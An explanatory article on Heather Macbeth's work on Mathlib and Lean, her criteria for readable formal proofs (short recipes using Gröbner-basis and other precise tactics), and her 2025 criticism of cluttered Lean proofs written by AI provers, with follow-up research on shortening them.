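# Heather Macbeth on AI systems, large language models and formal theorem proving

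## Who Macbeth is and how machine-checked proof works

Heather Macbeth is a geometer at Imperial College London and one of the maintainers of Mathlib, a communal library of mathematics for Lean, a computer program that checks proofs. Since 2023 she has spoken and written about how a proof changes when its author writes it for a computer to check, and in 2025 she extended that work to proofs that AI systems write. Her comments on AI are limited to what kind of proofs these systems produce and whether a proof that a computer accepts also helps a person understand the mathematics.

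Macbeth lists her research interests on her Imperial web page as Kähler geometry, which studies a class of curved spaces with complex-number coordinates, and geometric analysis, which applies differential equations to questions about shape. She was a graduate student at Princeton under Gang Tian, held posts at MIT and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and joined Fordham University in New York as an assistant professor in 2019. She is now a Senior Lecturer in Pure Mathematics at Imperial, on leave from Fordham. Sources disagree about her affiliation because she moved fairly recently. She was still teaching at Fordham in autumn 2024, and a caption in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) still places her there.

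Alongside geometry, Macbeth became interested in formalization, which means rewriting mathematics so that a computer can check it. She has written about 16,000 lines of Mathlib, on subjects such as Fourier series and smooth vector bundles, and is on the team that administers the project. With Arend Mellendijk and Michael Rothgang, she rewrote `field_simp`, a procedure that clears fractions from equations. Rothgang, in a list of *mathlib contributions*, describes the new version as faster and more predictable. At Fordham, she taught discrete mathematics with Lean exercises in four semesters across 2023 and 2024. Her lecture notes grew into a draft textbook, *The Mechanics of Proof*, which she calls "bilingual" between English and Lean.

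### What a formal proof is

A proof in a mathematics journal is written in prose and symbols, and it leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply. Referees judge whether the gaps are harmless. A formal proof has no such gaps and is written in a precise computer language, so a machine can check every logical step. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes the standard as an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that doing it in practice requires software.

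That software is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and have them checked. Nicolaas de Bruijn launched the first well-known one, Automath, in 1967. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, is both a proof assistant and a programming language. According to Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), it is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because Mathlib already contains so much mathematics.

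Mathlib matters because its users can build on existing theorems instead of starting from the axioms each time. In November 2024 it held more than 80,000 definitions and more than 160,000 theorems, in roughly 1.5 million lines of code from over 300 contributors. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024), by Jeremy Avigad, Johan Commelin, Macbeth and Adam Topaz, gives these figures. Contributors propose additions in public, and teams of maintainers and reviewers check the quality of each addition. Part of Macbeth's work, then, is to read other people's formal proofs and judge whether a correct proof is also good enough to keep.

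### One theorem, from statement to accepted proof

The joint article takes a theorem from a first course in linear algebra through the whole process. A linear map f sends vectors to vectors and respects addition and scaling. A nonzero vector x is an eigenvector of f if f only rescales it, so that f(x) = μx for some number μ, called its eigenvalue. The theorem states that two eigenvectors x and y with different eigenvalues μ and ν are linearly independent, meaning that if ax + by = 0 for some numbers a and b, then a and b are both 0.

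On paper the argument takes a few lines. Suppose ax + by = 0. Applying f to both sides gives μax + νby = 0, and multiplying the original equation by ν gives νax + νby = 0. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels the y terms and leaves (μ − ν)ax = 0. Since μ − ν and x are nonzero, a must be 0. The same argument with x and y exchanged gives b = 0.

In Lean, the person begins with the formal statement, which is the theorem in Lean's language. They have to declare a type for every object and label every assumption. The person declares a field K to supply the scalars, a vector space V over K, and a linear map f from V to itself. The label `hx` stands for the assumption that f(x) = μx, `hy` for f(y) = νy, and `hμν` for μ and ν being different. The conclusion comes after the assumptions, followed by the proof.

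The proof begins with the instruction `intro a b hab`, which fixes arbitrary scalars a and b and labels the assumption ax + by = 0 as `hab`. The person then writes a short calculation and justifies each step by naming a tactic, a small program that constructs part of the argument automatically.

| Step | Tactic | What the tactic fills in |
|---|---|---|
| (μ − ν)ax = (aμx + bνy) − ν(ax + by) | `module` | Expands the brackets and cancels terms. The equation holds for any vectors and scalars, so the tactic needs no facts about f. |
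| … = f(ax + by) − ν(ax + by) | `simp`, with `hx` and `hy` | Uses the linearity of f and the two eigenvector equations. |
| … = 0 | `simp`, with `hab` | Replaces ax + by with 0 and simplifies. |
| a = 0 and b = 0 | `simp_all` | Combines (μ − ν)ax = 0 with the assumptions that μ ≠ ν and that x and y are nonzero. |

The last step is shorter than its counterpart on paper. Once a is 0, the assumption ax + by = 0 becomes by = 0, and because y is nonzero, b is also 0, so there is no need to repeat the argument with the vectors swapped.

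A single tactic call can carry out several steps of reasoning. Avigad and colleagues work through the second row of the calculation by hand to show what `simp` does there. A Mathlib lemma called `map_add` splits f(ax + by) into f(ax) + f(by). Two applications of another lemma, `map_smul`, move the scalars outside, giving af(x) + bf(y). The assumptions `hx` and `hy` then turn f(x) into μx and f(y) into νy. The user doesn't have to write out these steps because Mathlib tags both lemmas as simplification rules, which lets `simp` find them. What the tactic can do therefore depends on what people have put in the library.

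`simp` is a general-purpose tactic that tries to simplify whatever it is given. `module` has a much narrower scope, proving only equations that hold for all vectors and scalars, but it is powerful within that scope. Mathlib's other specialized tactics include `ring`, for equations in ordinary commutative algebra, and `linarith`, for linear arithmetic, including inequalities. Macbeth's views on what makes a formal proof readable depend heavily on tactics with a precise scope.

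The text a person types is a set of instructions for building a proof. When Lean runs them, the tactics generate the detailed inferences, and Lean assembles these into a single expression. The kernel, the small trusted part of Lean, then checks that expression against the rules of the system. Lean's logical foundation is a version of dependent type theory, in which a proposition works like a data type and a proof of it works like an item of that type. Checking a proof therefore resembles a programming language's check that a variable holds a number and not text. The kernel's check does not depend on how the expression was produced, so if a tactic has a bug and produces a bad inference, the kernel should reject the result. Lean signals success by showing no errors. A person can write `sorry` to leave a gap for later, and Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete.

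The same machinery lets people change a theorem and see at once which steps of its proof fail. Avigad and colleagues try replacing the vector space with a module, a similar structure whose scalars need not allow division. With an arbitrary ring of scalars, Lean reports an error at the first step of the calculation, because that step needs bνy to equal νby, and multiplication in a ring may depend on the order. Requiring the ring to be commutative fixes that step, but the end of the proof still fails because it relies on the rule that if a scalar times a vector is zero, then one of the two is zero. That rule does not hold in every module. When it is added as an assumption, Lean accepts the more general theorem without any change to the text of the proof.

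They then extend the statement from two eigenvectors to a family of any size, search Mathlib, and find that it already contains essentially that theorem. Their version differs only in how the assumptions are phrased, so they conclude that it does not belong in the library. This is a human judgment about what is worth having, since the kernel would have accepted their version.

### When an AI system writes the proof

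An AI prover is a machine-learning system, often a large language model, that produces formal proofs a person would otherwise write. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, for example, to find formal proofs in Lean, and it performed at the level of a silver medallist at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A related task, autoformalization, is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical prose, including both statements and proofs, into a formal language such as Lean. A formal statement may not match what its author meant, even when its proof is valid.

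AI systems have made both tasks far easier since the joint article appeared. Taylor has published instructions that, by his account, let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model verify their own results in Lean. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement that year that its model Claude had formally verified Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, written over 11 days. That is more than eight times the length of all of Mathlib in late 2024. No one is likely to read a proof that long from end to end, so what a reader can get out of it becomes a practical problem.

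### Macbeth's public statements on AI

Macbeth has spoken and written little on the subject, and at first more about formal proof than about AI. On 17 February 2023 she spoke at a workshop on machine-assisted proofs at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles. In *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, Macbeth (2023) argued that formalized mathematics has its own aesthetic. She published a paper with the same title in 2024.

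In June 2023 the US National Academies held a workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning. Macbeth sat on the planning committee with Terence Tao and Yann LeCun, then at Meta (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning*, 2023). She also moderated the final session, a panel on the perspectives of mathematical organizations (chapter *Roles for Stakeholders*). These roles are only weak evidence of her opinions, because the committee only organized the event and the National Academies attribute the views in the proceedings to the individual participants. From 2023 to 2025 she also served on an advisory group of the American Mathematical Society, which asked the group to consider the effects of AI on research, publishing and education (American Mathematical Society, *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community*).

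The broadest predictions about AI that Macbeth has put her name to are in a November 2024 article written with three colleagues, and the text does not attribute them to her individually. The four expected "AI copilots" that combine neural networks with symbolic methods to make formalization considerably easier in the coming years. They also expected the technology to play a significant part in discovering new mathematics. At the time, they noted, general-purpose automation could help only with fairly straightforward proofs. They also warned that mathematicians "ought to be concerned" about how proof assistants and AI will change their subject, but did not specify which changes they feared. They recommended that established mathematicians take an active part in adopting the tools and guide their students by mathematical values.

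Macbeth was more specific when she spoke for herself. On 27 April 2025 she gave a talk at an autoformalization event at the Institute for Computational and Experimental Research in Mathematics (ICERM) in Providence. Her slides, *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025), criticize particular Lean proofs by AI systems and are her fullest known statement on the subject. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), published three days later, includes one direct quotation from her, about computation in research mathematics. Everything else it attributes to her is the reporter's paraphrase.

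She has made no known public statement on AI since then. In June 2025 she helped organize a workshop on large-scale formalization in Cambridge and co-led a two-week Lean workshop in New York for 57 early-career researchers, but the Simons Foundation's account of the New York workshop does not quote her. She is not listed in the working group behind Alper, Barany and colleagues' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls on mathematicians to protect the values of their discipline, and it is unclear whether she is among its more than 2,600 signatories. She also has no known statement on the risks of AI outside mathematics.

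In October 2026 her three co-authors, Avigad, Commelin and Topaz, returned to the subject without her in a post written with four others. They judged that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. They also had a more concrete worry than in 2024, that hurried formalization would produce expensive libraries that nobody uses. They described a project on sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. The team found the AI-generated code so laborious to clean up that it was better to discard it and start again, still with help from AI. They added that some of their closest friends and colleagues strongly oppose large-scale formalization with AI. Because experts are so divided, we can't infer from the post what Macbeth now thinks.

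## What she thinks makes a formal proof good

Macbeth worked out her standard for formal proofs before she applied it to AI. In the 2024 paper that shares its title with her IPAM talk, she compares prose and formal mathematics through five case studies. She argues that a pleasing formal proof has a short and simple recipe, which is not the same as the proof itself being short and simple.

In the recipe, the writer gives the facts to use and the procedures to run on them. The proof also includes everything those procedures generate. "Multiply out both sides and compare" is a short recipe even if the multiplication would fill a page. A prose writer who gives only the recipe leaves the reader to do the multiplication or take it on trust. In Lean, the computer does the multiplication, so the reader can read just the recipe.

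Macbeth concludes that formal writers should hand more mid-sized calculations to algorithms than prose writers do, and should also use more abstraction. Mathematicians often use abstraction to avoid calculation. In the abstract of her 2023 talk, Macbeth called it a paradox that formalizing a proof often adds both abstraction and computation.

"Mid-sized" excludes anything that needs a powerful computer. In the online tutorial *Algebraic computations in Lean*, Macbeth (2022) describes the target as the "mildly-painful calculation that might take a couple of paragraphs on paper". One example in its chapter *Using polyrith* uses a formula that turns a quaternion, a number with four real components x, y, z and w, into a 3 × 3 matrix. The task is to show that the matrix preserves lengths whenever x² + y² + z² + w² = 1. On paper this means multiplying the matrix by its transpose and checking nine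 entries, each a polynomial of degree four. In Lean the writer uses the same tactic for all nine checks.

### A worked example

The clearest case study concerns the Chebyshev polynomials, a sequence that starts with T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x and continues by the recurrence Tₙ₊₂ = 2xTₙ₊₁ − Tₙ. The next two are T₂ = 2x² − 1 and T₃ = 4x³ − 3x. The lemma to prove is a formula for multiplying them:

2TₘTₘ₊ₖ = T₂ₘ₊ₖ + Tₖ, for all natural numbers m and k.

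With m = k = 1, for instance, both sides equal 4x³ − 2x.

The proof is by induction on m. For m = 0 both sides are 2Tₖ, and for m = 1 the formula is the recurrence rearranged. The inductive step assumes the formula for m and m + 1, for every k, and shows that it holds for m + 2, which means 2Tₘ₊₂Tₘ₊ₖ₊₂ = T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₄ + Tₖ. A prose proof usually proves this with a chain of equalities.

| Expression | Reason |
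|---|---|
| 2Tₘ₊₂Tₘ₊ₖ₊₂ | Left side of the target |
| 2(2xTₘ₊₁ − Tₘ)Tₘ₊ₖ₊₂ | Recurrence for Tₘ₊₂ |
| 2x(2Tₘ₊₁Tₘ₊ₖ₊₂) − 2TₘTₘ₊ₖ₊₂ | Rearrangement |
| 2x(T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₃ + Tₖ₊₁) − (T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₂ + Tₖ₊₂) | The formula for m + 1 and for m |
| (2xT₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₃ − T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₂) + (2xTₖ₊₁ − Tₖ₊₂) | Rearrangement |
| T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₄ + Tₖ | Recurrence for T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₄ and for Tₖ₊₂ |

Macbeth's version omits the chain and states the five facts it uses: two inductive hypotheses and three instances of the recurrence. She leaves the rest to a Gröbner basis calculation, a standard algorithm that decides whether one polynomial equation follows algebraically from others. Here it can do so by finding a multiplier for each fact.

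| Fact | Written as an expression equal to 0 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis for m + 1 | 2Tₘ₊₁Tₘ₊ₖ₊₂ − T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₃ − Tₖ₊₁ | 2x |
| Hypothesis for m | 2TₘTₘ₊ₖ₊₂ − T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₂ − Tₖ₊₂ | −1 |
| Recurrence for Tₘ₊₂ | Tₘ₊₂ − 2xTₘ₊₁ + Tₘ | 2Tₘ₊ₖ₊₂ |
| Recurrence for T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₄ | T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₄ − 2xT₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₃ + T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₂ | −1 |
| Recurrence for Tₖ₊₂ | Tₖ₊₂ − 2xTₖ₊₁ + Tₖ | −1 |

Multiplying each expression by its multiplier and adding the results cancels everything except 2Tₘ₊₂Tₘ₊ₖ₊₂ − T₂ₘ₊ₖ₊₄ − Tₖ. Each of the five expressions is 0, so this one is too, which is what had to be proved. The combination is 2x times the hypothesis for m + 1, minus the hypothesis for m, plus terms from the recurrence. It has the same shape as the recurrence, in which each polynomial is 2x times the previous one minus the one before that. The chain of equalities also contains this pattern, but a reader has to pick it out from the rearrangements.

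The person still has to choose the five facts. The hypothesis for m + 1 is useful only if k is replaced by k + 1, and the hypothesis for m only if k is replaced by k + 2. In *Using polyrith*, Macbeth sets this choice as an exercise. She gives the student a broken Lean proof with deliberately irrelevant values, such as m + 37, and asks them to find the right ones.

### How a Gröbner basis calculation works

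Moving all the terms of each equation to one side turns every known fact into a polynomial equal to 0. If you multiply each of these known polynomials by any polynomial and add the results, the sum must also be 0. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums an ideal, and the algorithm has to decide whether the target polynomial belongs to it.

*Basics of polyrith*, another chapter of Macbeth's tutorial, has a small example from the geometry of curves. Suppose xz = y² and yw = z², and the target is z(xw − yz) = 0. The multipliers w and y work, because

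w(xz − y²) + y(yw − z²) = z(xw − yz).

Anyone can confirm this by expanding the brackets. Finding w and y is harder, since there are infinitely many polynomials to try.

One way to search systematically is to treat the known equations as rewriting rules: replace xz with y², and z² with yw, wherever they occur. The target expands to xzw − yz², which the rules turn into y²w − y²w, or 0. But the outcome can depend on which rule is applied first. In xz², replacing xz gives y²z, while replacing z² gives xyw. These must be equal, but neither contains xz or z², so the rules can't turn one into the other. The algorithm therefore adds a new rule that replaces y²z with xyw, and looks for further conflicts. In this example it finds one more, adds a rule that replaces x²yw with y⁴, and stops.

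The completed list is a Gröbner basis. The order of rewriting no longer affects the result, and a polynomial reduces to 0 exactly when it is a combination of the known ones. The solver now built into Lean uses a similar idea. The Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)* describes it as inspired by Gröbner basis procedures and treating polynomials as rewriting rules.

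In the Chebyshev proof, the algorithm treats x and the ten different T's as eleven unrelated unknowns. It uses no facts about Chebyshev polynomials beyond the five equations, so the person has to choose those equations well. The software can even treat Tₘ₊₂ and T₂₊ₘ as different unknowns, so students in the tutorial first put all the indices into a standard form.

Macbeth's tutorial does these calculations with the tactic `polyrith`, which Dhruv Bhatia wrote in 2022 while an undergraduate at Brown University. When Lewis (2022) announced it in *polyrith*, he explained that the tactic sent the equations over the internet to Sage, a computer algebra system, and received the multipliers. It then suggested a line of Lean containing the multipliers, for the writer to paste in place of `polyrith`. Lean checks that line by expanding brackets, so a mistake by Sage could not produce a false theorem.

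The method has limits. On the day of the announcement, one user tried the tactic on Pascal's hexagon theorem, a classical result about six points on a conic, using 12 equations in 24 unknowns. Sage ran out of time, and the user suspected that the statement also needed to rule out points that coincide. The basic method also misses some consequences. For ordinary numbers, x² = 0 implies x = 0, but the method can't show this because x is not a multiple of x². Macbeth said later in the thread that Lewis had written an extension for such cases, and regretted that too few people were available to review it.

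`polyrith` no longer works, because the Sage server it relied on has shut down. When Irving (2025) asked Lean users about alternatives in *Is there a substitute for polyrith yet?*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that requests, possibly from AI models, had overwhelmed the server. According to Mathlib's documentation, a newer tactic called `grobner` can finish the same kind of proof but can't suggest the explicit combination. Using `grobner` would make the Chebyshev proof shorter but slightly less informative, since a reader would still see the five facts but would have to work out the 2x and the other multipliers separately.

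### Search and abstraction

Macbeth's second example of a simple recipe for a long proof is the Kochen–Specker theorem, a result from the foundations of quantum mechanics. In geometric form, it states that it is impossible to mark directions in three-dimensional space so that every three mutually perpendicular directions include exactly one marked direction. Asher Peres found a set of 33 directions for which this is already impossible. His proof uses the set's symmetry to reduce the number of cases a reader must follow. John Harrison's formal proof uses a plain search through the cases instead.

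On paper, Peres's argument is clearly preferable, since few people would read the extra cases. In a formal proof, however, the writer must state the symmetry precisely and show that it preserves all the conditions. For a search, the writer only has to list the directions and tell the computer to try the possibilities. The search produces a longer proof from simpler instructions, though a reader may learn less from it about how the directions fit together.

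Her example in favor of abstraction is the Lax–Milgram theorem, which analysts use to show that certain differential equations have solutions. The theorem is about Hilbert spaces, which are vector spaces, possibly of infinite dimension, that have lengths and angles and in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges. Suppose B is a continuous function that assigns a number B(u, v) to each pair of vectors and is linear in each of them, and that for some fixed c > 0, B(u, u) is always at least c times the squared length of u. Then for every continuous linear function f from the space to numbers, there is exactly one vector u such that f(v) = B(u, v) for all v.

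A standard proof turns B into a linear map A from the space to itself and shows that every vector is a value of A. The assumption about B implies that Au is always at least c times as long as u. One step is to show that a limit of values of A is also a value of A. A textbook can prove this directly by taking a convergent sequence of values Auₙ, using the inequality to show that the vectors uₙ converge too, and applying A to their limit.

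That step hardly depends on vectors. It works for any suitably continuous map between spaces with a notion of distance, as long as the starting space has no missing limits and the map never shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. Mathlib contains this general lemma, so a formal writer can cite it instead of giving the argument about sequences. The resulting proof is more abstract than the textbook's but shorter, and other proofs can use the same lemma.

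A printed proof could also cite the general lemma or report the result of a search, but this often reads badly. Macbeth's explanation in 2023 was that algorithms and abstractions come across as "tonal shifts" in ordinary mathematical writing. A reader following an argument about vectors has to stop for a fact about much more general spaces, perhaps in another book. If the text reports that a computer checked the cases, the reader has to switch from following the argument to trusting it.

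A Lean proof doesn't have this break, because almost every line calls on something stored elsewhere that the reader can look up immediately. A line that runs a Gröbner basis calculation looks much like a line that cites a theorem, and a very general lemma is as easy to find as a specific one. This argument is persuasive for readers who work in Lean and know roughly what each tactic does. To anyone else, a short list of tactic names may be no more readable than a page of algebra. In her 2025 slides, Macbeth described proofs in this style as "hard to write but easy to read" for humans, but this is an experienced user's judgment rather than the result of a test on readers.

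### Whether understanding needs the details

Macbeth made the broader point behind the paper in an interview that Quanta Magazine published in April 2025. Even in research mathematics, she said, "there's still a lot in there that is actually computation." The Chebyshev lemma is a good example. A textbook would present the whole argument as a proof, but once the five facts are stated, only computation is left.

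The reporter then forecasts, without quoting Macbeth, that as computers take over such parts, mathematicians will put more effort into explanation and the main ideas and worry less about detail and rigor. The forecast also covers AI systems that would prove entire lemmas, which goes well beyond her case studies. A Gröbner basis calculation answers one precisely defined question by a known method, so a reader who sees the call knows what kind of reasoning it replaced, but can't infer anything comparable about an AI system's argument from the system's name.

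Two other mathematicians in the article doubted that details are so easy to give up. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said that his understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty" and not from the bigger picture. He added that abstraction works best for people who also understand the practical side. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagined a "divorce between rigor on the paper and rigor in your head", in which he would understand a new result as a whole without knowing all its details. He disliked that prospect but said he would have to make his peace with it. Both were talking about the future of mathematics with AI, not responding to Macbeth's paper.

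Her paper partly answers Granville. Whoever writes the Chebyshev proof in her style still has to choose which instances of the formula and the recurrence to use, and that takes some familiarity with the calculation. But her own tutorial also supports his side. It first gives students the proof on paper and then has them read the right values off it, so the short recipe comes after a calculation that somebody did by hand. Five case studies chosen by an expert can't show whether mathematicians who had only ever read such recipes could find the five facts for a new problem, because that depends on how people learn.

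Macbeth calls her account subjective and compares only different proofs of the same statement. This restriction keeps the comparison fair. Her criterion can help a writer choose between two proofs of the Chebyshev formula, for example, but not decide whether the formula was worth proving. It also leaves out much of what mathematicians mean by understanding a subject, such as finding better definitions or noticing that a theorem holds more generally.

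Litt's discomfort is partly temperamental, and an argument about style is unlikely to change that. In the calculations Macbeth has in mind, at least, readers can still recover the details, since anyone who has the multipliers can expand the brackets. By September 2026 Litt was more concerned with AI systems that resolve major open questions on their own. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) argued that people can deepen their understanding even as producing interesting mathematics comes to depend less on that understanding. He also thought it plausible that human understanding would stall by default if academic mathematics did not adapt, and he attributed that danger to the design of its institutions.

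## Her criticism of proofs written by AI systems

Macbeth applied this standard to AI in her ICERM talk of April 2025. She took Lean proofs from recent papers and technical reports about AI systems and showed each one next to a proof of her own. She praised the researchers for publishing so many examples, which many others don't do. She didn't name the systems because she was quoting "mostly to criticize".

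She gave her motive on a slide headed "The coming dystopia". Mathematicians might soon be able to have an AI system prove certain lemmas at the press of a button. She asked, "What if these proofs are terrible?" and whether they would impede our understanding of mathematics, but she didn't answer either question. A bad proof may do little harm if mathematicians only need to know that the lemma is true, since they already rely on many lemmas whose proofs they have never read. That argument is less convincing for Mathlib, where other people have to repair and generalize proofs, or for research, where the proof of one lemma often suggests how to prove the next.

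### The contest problems

Her seven examples come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and two American school contests, the AMC and the AIME. In the first four, she cleaned up the AI system's proof by hand. The simplest is about two classes whose average exam scores are 84 and 70 and whose sizes are in the ratio 3 to 4. The task is to show that (84m + 70a)/(m + a) = 76, where m and a are the numbers of students in the two classes. Macbeth sums up her version in one sentence: "After clearing denominators, this is a linear equation." Multiplying out leaves 8m = 6a, which is the given ratio, and the tactic `linarith` can finish the proof.

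A 1987 AIME problem, which takes more thought, gives integers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517 and asks for 3x²y². The usual solution on paper rewrites the equation as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507 and checks the divisors of 507. Macbeth instead observes that y² is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and has Lean check those 45 values. A reader learns more from the factorization about why there are so few solutions, but her instructions are simpler.

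In the other three examples she replaced the AI system's approach with a different one. Problem 4 of the 1990 AIME asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

A contestant is supposed to notice that x² − 10x appears three times and call it u. Multiplying by all three denominators then gives

(u − 45)(u − 69) + (u − 29)(u − 69) − 2(u − 29)(u − 45) = 0.

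The u² terms cancel and leave −64u + 2496 = 0. In terms of x this is −64(x − 13)(x + 3) = 0, so the positive solution is 13.

Macbeth's proof has two instructions: clear denominators, then use a Gröbner basis calculation to show that (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0 follows from the known equations, so nobody has to spot u. The same method solves a 1991 AIME problem, which is to find csc x + cot x as a fraction m/n given that sec x + tan x = 22/7. Once the writer has noted that no denominator is zero, the algorithm can treat sin x and cos x as two unknowns whose squares add up to 1. It finds that 15(m/n) = 29 without the trigonometric identities a student would normally use.

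Her last example is problem 6 of the 1983 IMO. For the sides a, b and c of a triangle, the task is to prove that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Macbeth starts from another expression:

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)².

Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so factors like a + b − c are positive. Squares are never negative, so none of the three terms can be negative. Expanding the sum and halving it gives the expression in the problem. With sides 3, 2 and 2, the three terms are 9, 3 and 0, and the original expression equals 6.

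Anyone can check this proof in a few minutes, but it doesn't explain how Macbeth found the three terms. A person had to supply that idea, whereas the algorithm does the hard part in the AIME examples. The proof is "easy to read" only in the sense that it is easy to follow, and many mathematicians want more than that from a proof.

### What she thought was wrong

The first of Macbeth's two complaints was clutter. She said that much of one AI system's solution was irrelevant and that the model "does not understand the full strength of the automation it is using", naming `linarith` and `simp`. A proof might, for example, derive several inequalities one by one before calling a tactic that would have found them anyway. A reader can't easily tell that those lines are unnecessary. She saw the same problem in all of the first four examples and blamed the training, which rewarded the systems for producing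 a proof but not for making it short or good.

Her second complaint was about the methods used in AI proofs. She wanted a few steps that each call a standard algorithm with a precise scope, and she hadn't seen many AI proofs like that. Cleaning up a proof wouldn't resolve this complaint, because even a streamlined proof can use one of many methods.

Seven hand-picked contest problems can't show how common either fault was, and she did not compare the AI proofs with typical human ones. But six months later, the AI researchers Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) made the first complaint in *ProofOptimizer*, and they also blamed rewards that depend only on correctness. They cited the AI prover Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO, which runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

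Gu and colleagues differ from Macbeth on automation, however. They complained that provers use strong tactics where a simple step would do, while Macbeth complained that provers don't take advantage of the tactics they call. A proof can have both faults, but the remedies conflict. Macbeth is happy to use a lot of computation on one step, provided the reader knows what kind of calculation it is.

### Why AI systems neglected these tactics

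Macbeth offered three tentative reasons why AI systems rarely wrote in her preferred style. One was that the key tactics were fairly new. `polyrith` and `positivity` both date from 2022. Macbeth wrote `positivity` with Mario Carneiro, and it proves that an expression is positive or nonnegative from the signs of its parts. New features do reach AI systems late. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training data of recent models ends before the latest Mathlib releases. But both tactics were more than two years old by the time of the talk, so their newness is at best part of the explanation.

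Her second reason is convincing for `polyrith` but not for `positivity`, which stays in the finished proof. `polyrith` replaces itself with code that contains the multipliers it found, so a model that learns from the finished proof gets the results of the search without learning how to run it. But if Buzzard was right to suspect that AI models had overwhelmed the `polyrith` server, some systems were calling the tactic by late 2025.

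The third reason was that people rarely write this way, so models have few examples in ordinary mathematical prose to imitate. This fits her earlier argument that such steps read awkwardly on paper. But many provers also learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try out proofs and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. They could find the style this way without any human examples. However, if every accepted proof earns the same reward, training doesn't favor the readable ones. The reward she criticized earlier in the talk therefore probably matters more than any of these three reasons.

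Lean's automation has also changed since then. A newer general tactic, `grind`, combines several solvers, and each can use the facts the others find. Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics* compares it to a shared whiteboard. The `grobner` tactic, which runs only the polynomial part of `grind`, arrived in September 2025. Morrison (2025), in *cutsat and grobner macro frontends to grind #29468*, tested it with the old `polyrith` tests. Unlike `polyrith`, `grobner` stays in the finished code, so future models can learn from examples of its use.

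`grobner` also fits Macbeth's standard better than `grind`. A reader who sees `grobner` knows the step is polynomial algebra, while `grind` could have used any of several kinds of reasoning.

Shen, Guo and colleagues returned to the method behind `polyrith` in *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4*. With their tactic `gb_solve`, the computer algebra system can run on the user's own machine. The tactic also has a mode for deductions that the basic method misses, such as x = 0 from x² = 0. It isn't a direct replacement for `polyrith`, because the user has to state the problem in the language of ideals and the tactic accepts only polynomials with rational coefficients.

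Inequalities remain harder to automate. In December 2025 Irving tried `grind` on 0 ≤ x² − 2x + 1 and it failed, although the right-hand side equals (x − 1)². The 1983 Olympiad problem needs a much less obvious rewriting of the same kind, and `grind` was not built to find it.

### Training AI systems to write better proofs

Macbeth thought AI systems could probably trim the obvious clutter "with a little bit of effort". She pointed to ImProver, a system by Ahuja, Avigad and two colleagues that used a general-purpose language model to rewrite Lean proofs. It could shorten human-written proofs, but according to Gu and colleagues, this kind of method was ineffective on the very long proofs written by the strongest AI provers.

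They trained a small language model to shorten proofs. In each round the model proposed four new versions of each of 145,000 proofs. Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the model learned from the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. Nobody had to supply examples of good editing. To shorten a new proof, the system generates many candidates, keeps the shortest that Lean accepts, and starts again from that one.

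Gu and colleagues tested the system on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, a leading AI prover at the time. It cut the average length from 334 to 75 tokens (small units of code) on miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated school and olympiad problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench, which uses harder problems from an undergraduate contest. One Putnam proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. Most of the text in the miniF2F proofs was therefore unnecessary, which strongly supports Macbeth's first complaint. The results also support her explanation, because a model rewarded for brevity learned to write shorter proofs.

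Brevity is only part of what she wanted. Lu and colleagues found that a proof's length is a poor guide to how long Lean takes to check it, because some short tactics require a lot of computation. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and gives it a searchable collection of 9,237 editing strategies. Each strategy comes with instructions for when and how to apply it, its likely effect on checking time, and the versions of Lean it works with. One part of the system plans the edits, another makes them, and a third repairs whatever Lean rejects. The system removed over 70% of the text from contest proofs but only a little over 20% from proofs in research projects. Research proofs depend on many more lemmas from elsewhere, which makes valid simplifications harder to find.

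In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) thank Macbeth for contacting them to suggest one of their three measures of a proof. It counts the different lemmas from outside the proof that the text mentions by name, and a lower count is better. The other two measures count tactics and separate subproofs. Her suggestion suits her own style, in which a writer calls an algorithm instead of looking up and citing a lemma for every small step. The acknowledgment is the only known sign that she returned to the subject after the talk, and it does not quote her.

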